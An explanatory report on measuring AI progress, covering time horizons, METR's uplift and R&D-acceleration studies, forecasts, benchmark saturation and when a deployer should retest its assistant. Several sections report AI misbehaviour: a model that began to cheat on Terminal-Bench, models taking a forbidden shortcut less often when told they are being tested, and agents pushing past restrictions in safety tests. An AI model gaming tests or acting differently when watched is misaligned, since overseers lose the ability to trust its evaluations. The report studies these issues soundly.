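Naam is right that agents are much less reliable on real research tasks than their benchmark horizons suggest. A gap of about ten times at 50% success seems a reasonable reading of OpenAI's data, but the larger ratios depend heavily on the method of calculation. The data give much weaker support for the claim that real-world progress is slow, because the estimated rate of progress depends on the success rate chosen and researchers changed which tasks they delegated during the period.

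### Work that needs judgement

METR's November update includes some tasks that computers can't score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers graded the designs. A year ago the designs were "clearly below the bar", and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar". But according to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, so a design can apparently meet the bar and still be no use to the people who would run it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

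METR (2026) had found similar weaknesses in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. The model solved some software tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tried. But it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue, a mistake that can lead a fast agent to produce a lot of useless work. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers also criticised their agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

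Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving at it. He finds rapid progress in nearly every area he examines, including on a benchmark of conceptual arguments in philosophy and decision theory, and thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

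The distinction is sound, and METR's year-on-year comparison supports it. The "couple of years" is much less certain. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, and Epoch AI found its evidence of acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. A deployer deciding what to delegate this month also has to judge the model by its current ability, however fast it may be improving.

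### Mistakes on easy questions

Models also fail at things that almost anybody can do. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy, building them from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Of the 18 models they tested, the best five answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, so the benchmark looks solved.

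The researchers then counted a question as passed only if a model consistently got it right, both on repeated tries and on close variants. The average for the top five models fell to 86%, so they failed about one easy question in seven. Repetition lowers the pass rate even when a model's errors are random. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

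Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. A company with thousands of customers will often see the worst, because they ask the same thing in thousands of slightly different ways. If the appliance seller's customers start sending photographs of cracked hobs, its assistant will be doing the kind of work where the best models make most of their easy mistakes.

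### Whether people get more done

A model can complete more tasks without saving its users much time if writing instructions and correcting the results takes up the time they gain. To find out whether it saves time, researchers have to compare people working under different conditions.

METR's first attempt to measure AI's effect on real work, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI than on tasks where they couldn't, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The estimate is now out of date because the tools available then are long outdated.

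METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten programmers from the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, and the newcomers 4% faster. The confidence intervals ran from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the newcomers, so both included zero.

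METR considers those results unreliable because programmers had become too reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial, and one said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some from joining. The true speed-up was probably larger than the estimates, but the trial can't show by how much.

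METR's newest study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids part of this problem by giving everybody the same job and an AI to do it with. In this pilot, published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus users achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

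That is good evidence that a better model can make people faster, at least on one task. It compares two models, so it can't show how much either speeds people up compared with using no AI. The task was also scored by running time, which a computer can measure, and AI is strongest at this kind of task.

Even a large speed-up on one task may do little for a whole job. In July, METR (2026) set out a formula for a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else:

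U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the overall gain in output, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. METR didn't know the right value of σ for AI research, so it tried a range.

The value chosen for σ makes a large difference. Suppose coding took 40% of a person's time and is now ten times faster. If code and the other work are useful only in fixed proportions (σ = 0), output rises to 1.6 times its earlier level. If extra code can partly replace the other work, output rises to 2.5 times that level at σ = 1 (the limit of the formula as σ approaches 1) and 4.6 times at σ = 2. The gain in an office where every change needs a meeting and a signature is probably near the bottom of that range.

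Faster work also isn't always more valuable. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI tools and asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable). One reason the two can differ is that people may change which tasks they do. Some programmers in the second trial said they now chose tasks that suited AI. An agent may write a report much faster than a person could, but the time saved has little value if nobody would otherwise have commissioned the report.

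### What the appliance seller can infer

Suppose the company that sells kitchen appliances learns that a new model has beaten the previous record on the Epoch Capabilities Index by five points. How much the company can infer from this depends on which of its tasks it is considering.

The coding agent used by the company's contractor does the work most like the benchmarks, because its instructions are fairly complete and the contractor can run tests to see whether the code works. The company can reasonably expect the new model to finish more of these jobs, but the contractor's bill is unlikely to fall in proportion if most of the contractor's week goes to finding out what the sales department needs.

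The refund questions are also a promising case, because the assistant has to apply a written policy and the company already knows the right answers for past customers. A gain on public tests makes an improvement on the January version more likely, but the company still has to rerun the old cases to find out whether the new error rate is one in ten or one in a hundred.

A gain on the public index is almost no evidence that a model has become better at handling questions about cracked hobs. Customers describe the damage vaguely or send a photograph, and the right response may be to ask another question. A model can gain several points on the index without getting any better at this.

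The company could also keep a small version of OpenAI's record. For each kind of task, staff would note whether the assistant succeeded, failed or had an unclear result, and whether anyone had to step in. They should record unclear results separately, because leaving them out may make the success rate look too high. To compare one model with the next, the company should test both on the same tasks. Otherwise, one may look better only because it got easier questions, such as ones about delivery times.

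## Whether the pace will last

Developers improve their models by training them with more computing power, finding better algorithms, rewarding models on tasks that a computer can check and, increasingly, having AI do part of the research. Progress from any of these methods could speed up or run out. Forecasters who weighed the methods differently have reached very different conclusions, and several have had to revise their forecasts within months.

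### What drives progress

Computing power, or compute, costs money, so its growth depends on how much developers can earn and raise. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. This acceleration can't last long, since two years of tenfold growth would turn $50 billion of revenue into $5 trillion. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in both training compute and research staff to slow.

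Better algorithms let developers train equally good models with less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed, researchers call it a compute multiplier of two. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Testing new ideas takes compute, so a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks grew quickly because it started small. If it takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it tenfold and spend only 9% more in total. Once it takes up half the budget, the same tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) also raises the possibility that returns diminish as developers keep applying reinforcement learning to the same underlying model.

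AI's contribution to AI research can compound, because a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. This compounding could still stall if experiments have to wait for compute, or if the remaining human work proves hard to automate.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the size of that contribution comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

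Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the access METR had in making this estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

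The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's score had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 it has risen by about 29 points a year. METR puts the new rate at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

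METR guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life".

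Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers can see how METR arrived at 1.9, but not why it settled on 80% or ruled out compute. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

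An earlier episode shows how much a public version can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

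The evidence for the speed-up is fairly strong, at least on tasks with clear answers, but the 80% figure is an informed guess that the public cannot verify.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning. She is employed by METR but took no part in the assessment. Her starting point is that a model's capability depends on its effective compute:

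effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

The growth rates of training compute and compute multipliers add up. Suppose each supplied half of the growth before the acceleration. If total growth doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, compute multipliers have to grow three times as fast. If they had supplied two thirds of the growth, they would have to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

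Researchers need both labour and compute for experiments to find these improvements. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. Without extra compute, researchers would need four to nine times as much labour to find improvements two to three times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that the speed-up needed today is perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

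The match is only limited reassurance, because people may overestimate their own speed-up and the square roots are an assumption. If labour is instead a poor substitute for compute, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weight on each, a labour speed-up of L would multiply the rate of discovery by 2 / (1 + 1/L), so even unlimited labour couldn't more than double it. In that case, either AI is also helping researchers to learn more from each experiment, or its share of the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks.

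### How earlier forecasts fared

In August 2025, Greenblatt judged that progress was somewhat faster than the historical average but slower than the fastest predictions, in which time horizons reached eight hours by then. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years. At that rate, they would reach about 15 hours by 20 November 2026 starting from METR's original estimate for GPT-5, or 24 hours starting from its revised estimate. Kinniment and colleagues published a figure of 27 hours that day, so his forecast was too low, but possibly not by much. His rate compares less well with METR's fitted trend, in which horizons double every 3.6 months.

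In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance of more than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. By March, after METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she considered this much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December. METR's estimate of 27 hours is far closer to her January forecast. The new tasks differ from the old ones, but even 62 hours, which a large measurement error would allow, is well short of 100. She had good reasons to revise her forecast, such as agents completing some very well-specified projects that would take people weeks. But she had also warned that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was noisy.

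An analysis posted on LessWrong in early 2026 predicted that growth in time horizons would begin slowing towards the old seven-month doubling time in 2026, and reach it by 2027, as reinforcement learning came to take up a sizeable share of compute. METR's November figures show no such slowdown, although a trend fitted over a long period is slow to reveal a recent change. The prediction for 2027 could still prove right.

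These forecasters did worse at predicting how a given horizon would affect research. Greenblatt thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially once models could reliably do month-long tasks. The LessWrong writer associated a doubling of research speed with horizons of about six months. Anthropic appears to have reached a large speed-up while the best public models had horizons of 27 hours. Its internal models are stronger, but probably not by enough to close that gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

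### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the group's forecasters, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to 75%. The group then shortened its forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would give up all its human software engineers to keep from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

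Less than three months later, METR's assessment overturned those forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take it to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They tried several methods:

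| Method | Estimated arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

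The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be, because the methods draw heavily on METR's estimate and on data from Anthropic. If those are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. The February date also comes from runs to which the model had assigned a very low probability, and the group couldn't establish what was wrong with the model. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That estimate seems a more reasonable response to one heavily redacted assessment.

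### The case for slower change

Progress could slow even if METR measured it correctly. On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, the commenter popst argues that developers are scaling expensive methods from a very low base, which would produce a burst of progress that fades as costs rise. Popst also notes that progress on the Epoch index sped up at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help with coding, so AI can't have caused that acceleration.

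METR's comparison already allows for part of this, since its baseline begins in March 2024 and so includes much of the earlier burst. But the argument about costs applies to the new acceleration too. Results from public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's internal models rule this out, but outsiders can't test those models. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers together also suggests that part of the 1.9 comes from something particular to Anthropic or to its measurements.

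A slowdown seems more likely over several years than over the next one. Compute will eventually become too expensive to keep multiplying, and new ideas will get harder to find. But if AI keeps adding research labour faster than ideas get harder to find, progress could speed up before either limit slows it. Nobody outside the leading developers has the data to say whether the speed-up or the slowdown will come first.

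### Which decisions need a forecast

For many decisions, a deployer doesn't have to know whether the pace will last. In three months, time horizons would grow 1.3-fold at the old doubling time of seven months and 1.8-fold at the recent one of 3.6 months. That difference is well within the uncertainty about what today's models can do. Over three years, time horizons would grow about 35-fold at the old rate and about 1,000-fold at the new one. Neither figure is a credible prediction, but the gap between them shows how quickly a small disagreement about the rate can change the projected outcome by a large amount.

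The appliance seller doesn't need a forecast of AI progress for its ban on refund decisions, because it can lift or restore the ban in a day. It only has to commit to rerunning the refund cases and name somebody to do it. The same applies to choosing between two models, provided the company can easily switch later.

A company needs a forecast of AI progress before it signs a three-year contract with one developer or stops training new support staff, because it couldn't quickly undo either decision. It also needs one when safeguards take a long time to build. If a system for monitoring its AI assistant takes nine months to set up, the company has to design it for the assistant it will have by then, which may be able to take actions that today's can't.

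For these decisions, a range of dates is more useful than a single date. Mowshowitz advises making plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027, and the same approach suits ordinary purchases. The appliance seller could sign for one year with an option to renew, even at a higher price, and keep enough trained staff to take over if the assistant fails. It would pay somewhat more if progress were slow, but its support department wouldn't depend on one developer or one forecast.

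## Why test results go out of date

Anyone who reruns an old test should also check whether the test is still valid. In January, the appliance seller's 400 questions gave a fair picture of how its assistant handled deliveries and returns. By June, the same questions could make the assistant look better or worse than it is, even if the company ran them correctly.

### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't get much above 93%. AI companies have since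 stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

A near-perfect score is a poor guide to how often a model fails, because it is based on very few failures. If a model gets 50 out of 100 questions right, a 95% confidence interval puts its true failure rate between about 40% and 60%. If it gets 98 right, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 7%. The second interval is narrower in percentage points, but the model could be failing on one question in 180 or one in 14. At those rates, a company with 2,000 customer conversations a month would get 11 bad answers or 140.

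METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so saturation shows up as a very wide interval around the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to about eight hours or about 20 hours.

SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, can no longer reliably rank neighbouring agents in its top ten. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that their scores differ by less than the errors in the automated tests that produce them. A buyer who picks the fourth-placed agent over the fifth is relying mostly on noise.

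The broadest survey of the problem covers 60 text benchmarks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the error expected in that gap:

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²), where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here n is the number of questions. The index S approaches 1 as the gap becomes too small to distinguish from noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high saturation.

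That count depends heavily on the choice to divide by the square root of n instead of the usual n, which keeps a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. For example, Humanity's First Exam is a set of 544 easy questions on which Kelly and colleagues at Google found that the top five models scored between 96% and 98%. Its index is 0.85 (high saturation) with the square root, but 0.02 (low) with the full 544. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to dividing by n, only 18% of their benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, but the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. Their study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

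A deployer can suspect saturation when all the candidate models score within a point or two of each other, or when the few remaining failures turn out to be faults in the questions. The deployer needn't throw the test away. If the appliance seller's assistant answers every delivery question correctly, those questions can't help the company choose between two good models, but they would still expose a bad update.

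### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close variants of them, get into a model's training data. The model can then recall answers it was supposed to work out. If a quarter of a test has leaked and the model gets all of those questions right, a model with a true success rate of 80% will score 85%.

Training data can affect a model's test scores even when it doesn't include the questions themselves. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from public code repositories, and Akhtar and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI that scores increasingly reflected how much of those repositories a model had seen in training. Descriptions of tests can also affect scores. The review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models further on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models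 then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, without mentioning that they were being tested.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions are kept secret. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle whether secrecy slows saturation. Secrecy can't stop developers from training on the same type of task, and that training may raise scores through real improvement.

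The appliance seller's questions come from its own customers, so they are probably not on the web. But the company sends them to the developer every time it runs the test, so it should check whether its contract lets the developer train on them. The company can also spoil its own test. If the contractor keeps adjusting the assistant's instructions until all 400 answers are right, the score will mostly reflect how well the instructions fit those 400 questions, rather than how well the assistant answers new ones.

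The simplest check is to write new questions of the same type and difficulty. A much lower score on the new questions suggests that the model has seen the old ones or that somebody has tuned the system to them. Reproducing errors in the answer key is even more suspicious. An MMLU score well above 93% would therefore be a warning sign, because the model would probably have to match some of the key's wrong answers to reach it.

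### Better ways of using the same model

When people find better prompts or tools for a model, or let it use more computation, its old test results understate what it can do, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

In August, for example, the programmer jumploops (2026, *Sol loves to cheat*) took tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs that an agent carries out by typing commands. GPT-5.5 had failed these tasks when running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. jumploops added a supervising agent that made other agents write a design and a plan before starting work, and tasks that had failed, including one on assembling DNA, then succeeded.

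This shows that elicitation can matter, but it is weak evidence of how much. jumploops started with failed tasks, some of which might have been solved on a second attempt anyway. The system later reached 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but by then it was using the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which had begun to cheat.

Giving a model several attempts at a task is another way to get more out of it. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success and a program can recognise a correct answer, five attempts raise the chance to 83%. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because models tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. A planning step may help more than repeated attempts because it changes how the model approaches the problem.

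Published comparisons measure a model together with the software around it. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientists' own research tasks, Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code completed 30.0% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex completed 22.4%. Some of that gap may come from the two coding agents, so a company that uses neither could see a different gap.

The appliance seller's most useful warning would come from staff who get correct refund decisions by first asking the assistant to quote the relevant policy clause. The January error rate of one in nine would then be partly due to the instructions the assistant was given. Fraudsters are also looking for better prompts. A prompt that extracts another customer's address may have worked in January, before anyone had thought of it, so a security test can go out of date as soon as attackers learn a new technique.

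### Models that recognise a test

Many models can now tell, or at least suspect, that they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a report on how well people and software can monitor AI agents. According to the report, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also gives this figure.

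The 96% doesn't show that the model behaved differently in those runs. A model can raise the possibility of a test and dismiss it, or conclude that it is being tested and act as it would have anyway. To find out whether the belief affects behavior, evaluators need to compare runs that differ only in whether the model believes it is being tested.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, made such a comparison at OpenAI. They studied long tasks in which an agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. The success rate moved in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

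All six models in the study also did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, whereas people usually worry that models will do better in tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a restriction it would respect in ordinary work.

One newer model seems to behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very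 tentative. This comparison tested only one added line, picked as the most "telling" change from an earlier post, in one environment.

Anthropic's own audit comes closer than AISI's figure to showing changed behaviour, because investigators looked for cases where awareness of a test shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they examined Mythos 5.2's internal states, and that an AI judge connected such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

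Earlier studies also disagree about the effect of test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes one study in which it had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download) and another in which stated awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. The effect probably depends on the model and the type of test, so a deployer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points from every safety score.

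Asking a model afterwards whether it recognised a test doesn't reveal whether it did so while taking the test, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

A deployer can check whether test results differ from results on similar cases in real use. It can also run the same cases with and without a sentence that identifies them as tests. If the appliance seller's test customers are all called Test User and have order numbers that are all zeros, real messages with the names removed would be harder to recognise as tests.

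### New customers, new questions, old answers

A test result can also go out of date because the work has changed, whereas the other causes lie in the model or in how people test it. Suppose the assistant answers 97% of delivery questions correctly and 60% of questions about damaged hobs. If customers ask only about deliveries, it is right 97% of the time. Once a fifth of them ask about damaged hobs instead, it is right about 90% of the time, but the old test would still show 97% because the assistant answers each kind of question as well as before.

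A change in the documents or the law can do more damage, because it makes the answer key wrong. Since the new consumer law came in, the January test has awarded a mark for telling customers the wrong period for returns. An assistant that gave the correct period would lose that mark, so the company might reject an improvement.

Large developers have the same difficulty. OpenAI argues that tests for agents should match real use in both the mix and the length of tasks. After incidents with a model that worked for long periods, it paused the model's internal deployment and built new tests from the failures. It reports that improving results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is good evidence that the tests measured something relevant.

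Outside evaluators usually can't do this, because developers can't share private conversations with them, as OpenAI also notes. Deployers are better placed. The appliance seller already has its customers' messages, though privacy law limits how it can use them. It could sort a recent sample by topic and compare it with the 400 questions in an afternoon, and it would quickly notice the messages about cracked hobs.

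### Tests that were never valid for the purpose

A test is valid for a purpose if its results justify the conclusions people draw from them. Some tests that look out of date were never valid for their purpose. New questions can restore a test that was once valid but can't fix one that has always measured the wrong thing.

SWE-bench Verified became less reliable as developers trained on the public repositories it draws from, but some of its automated tests had rejected working solutions from the start. MMLU also had faulty questions when it was released. They mattered little while the best model scored 43.9%, but became a serious limitation once the leading models were only a few points apart.

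A benchmark can appear saturated because of its scoring rule, even when its tasks are sound. Hu rescored existing runs on eight benchmarks and found that much of their apparent saturation came from scoring each run only as a pass or a fail. On ALE-Bench, a set of contest problems on which a program can always do better, the contest score separates the top ten agents, but they tie when the pass mark is the median human's result. A harder pass mark would only delay the next tie. In a rerun of Terminal-Bench, models with equal pass rates differed more than tenfold on a quantity that its tests don't measure.

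Better scoring, such as a graded score, doesn't make a tidy task more realistic. Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other people and on goals that change partway through.

A company can tell the two problems apart by asking whether the result would have predicted performance in real use on the day of the test. The appliance seller's test probably would have predicted how well the assistant handled delivery questions, but it would not have predicted how well the assistant cancelled orders, because none of the 400 questions required it to act. The seller therefore has to write a new test for cancellations, using a copy of its order system so that mistakes don't affect real orders.

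### Refreshing a test set without losing the comparison

If the company replaces its questions without linking the old test to the new one, it can't tell whether a lower score means a worse assistant or a harder test. It can link them by giving both tests to the same system or by including some of the same questions in both.

Suppose the January assistant scores 88% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, while the June assistant scores 82% on the new ones. Comparing 82% with 88% would suggest a decline, but on the same new questions the assistant has improved by 12 points. The company can also convert the June result to the old scale with odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

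old test, January: 0.88 / 0.12 = 7.33
new test, January: 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33
ratio: 7.33 / 2.33 = 3.14
new test, June: 0.82 / 0.18 = 4.56
June on the old scale: 4.56 × 3.14 = 14.3, or about 93%

This assumes that the new questions are harder by the same factor for both assistants. The assumption fails if the June model has seen the old questions or if it improved on only one type of question.

The method also requires that the January assistant still be available, and after a silent update it may not be. The only link between the old and new results is then the questions that both test sets share. The company should keep perhaps a quarter of the old set, choosing questions whose correct answers haven't changed and which the assistant gets neither always right nor always wrong. Questions that every version answers correctly don't show how the versions differ. An open-weight model stored on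 the company's own computers could serve as a second link, because nobody else can update it.

The company should save the full answers as well as the scores. Hu could rescore old runs because other people had released them. Similarly, a company that has kept its January answers can apply a corrected answer key or a finer scoring rule to both versions. For tasks with a measurable result, such as a program's speed, Hu proposes scoring the result as a ratio to dated reference results and reporting cost separately.

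New questions should come mainly from a random sample of recent conversations. OpenAI does something similar before releasing a model. It removes identifying details from recent conversations and has the new model continue them. Questions taken from complaints are also valuable, but they should go in a separate set with its own score. A test made up only of the current assistant's failures would favour almost any replacement, because the replacement would get some of them right by luck, and the test would not detect new mistakes on questions the current assistant gets right.

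Writing good test questions takes work. Terminal-Bench-Science received 920 proposals for tasks and accepted 70 for its first version, after reviewers had checked that each was realistic, difficult and possible to score objectively. It plans regular releases in which scientists can add tasks and repair old ones. The appliance seller needs far less, but someone who knows the returns law should check each new answer, and the seller should record which version of the test produced each score. Akhtar and colleagues also advise benchmark designers to decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. A company that waits until it has the results may be tempted to retire the questions its preferred model got wrong.

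## How often to test again

The appliance seller tested its assistant in January and had not tested it again by June. It could have set a date for the next test, chosen a measurement that would trigger one, or decided which events would reopen the approval. Most deployers need all three, because one may catch a change that another misses. Nobody has established the best mixture, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists how often to monitor among the field's open questions.

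### Calendar, threshold or event

A company that reviews by calendar repeats its tests every month or quarter, whatever has happened in between. This is the most dependable way to find a change that nobody announced, such as the new model version that the seller's developer released in April. But the test dates don't depend on the risk, so a company that tests on 1 April and 1 July could miss an update made on 2 April for almost three months.

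Reviewing by threshold means testing again when a measurement reaches a level chosen in advance. The seller could count the discounts its assistant offers each week and review the assistant when the number doubles. More change then leads to more testing, but only if somebody is measuring the right thing. In March nobody at the company was counting questions about cracked hobs, so no threshold could have prompted a review.

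An event, such as a new permission, can prompt a review on the same day, but only if the person who knows about the event also knows that it matters. The contractor who let the assistant cancel orders thought of the change as part of a repair.

### Events that reopen an approval

The company can avoid relying on the contractor's judgement by writing down beforehand which events count:

| Event | At the appliance seller | What to check first |
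|---|---|---|
| A new model or version | The developer updates the model in April | All 400 questions, including the refund cases |
| New tools or permissions | The assistant can now cancel orders | Whether it cancels the right ones, on a copy of the order system |
| A new group of users | Customers start using it at night | A sample of the night-time conversations |
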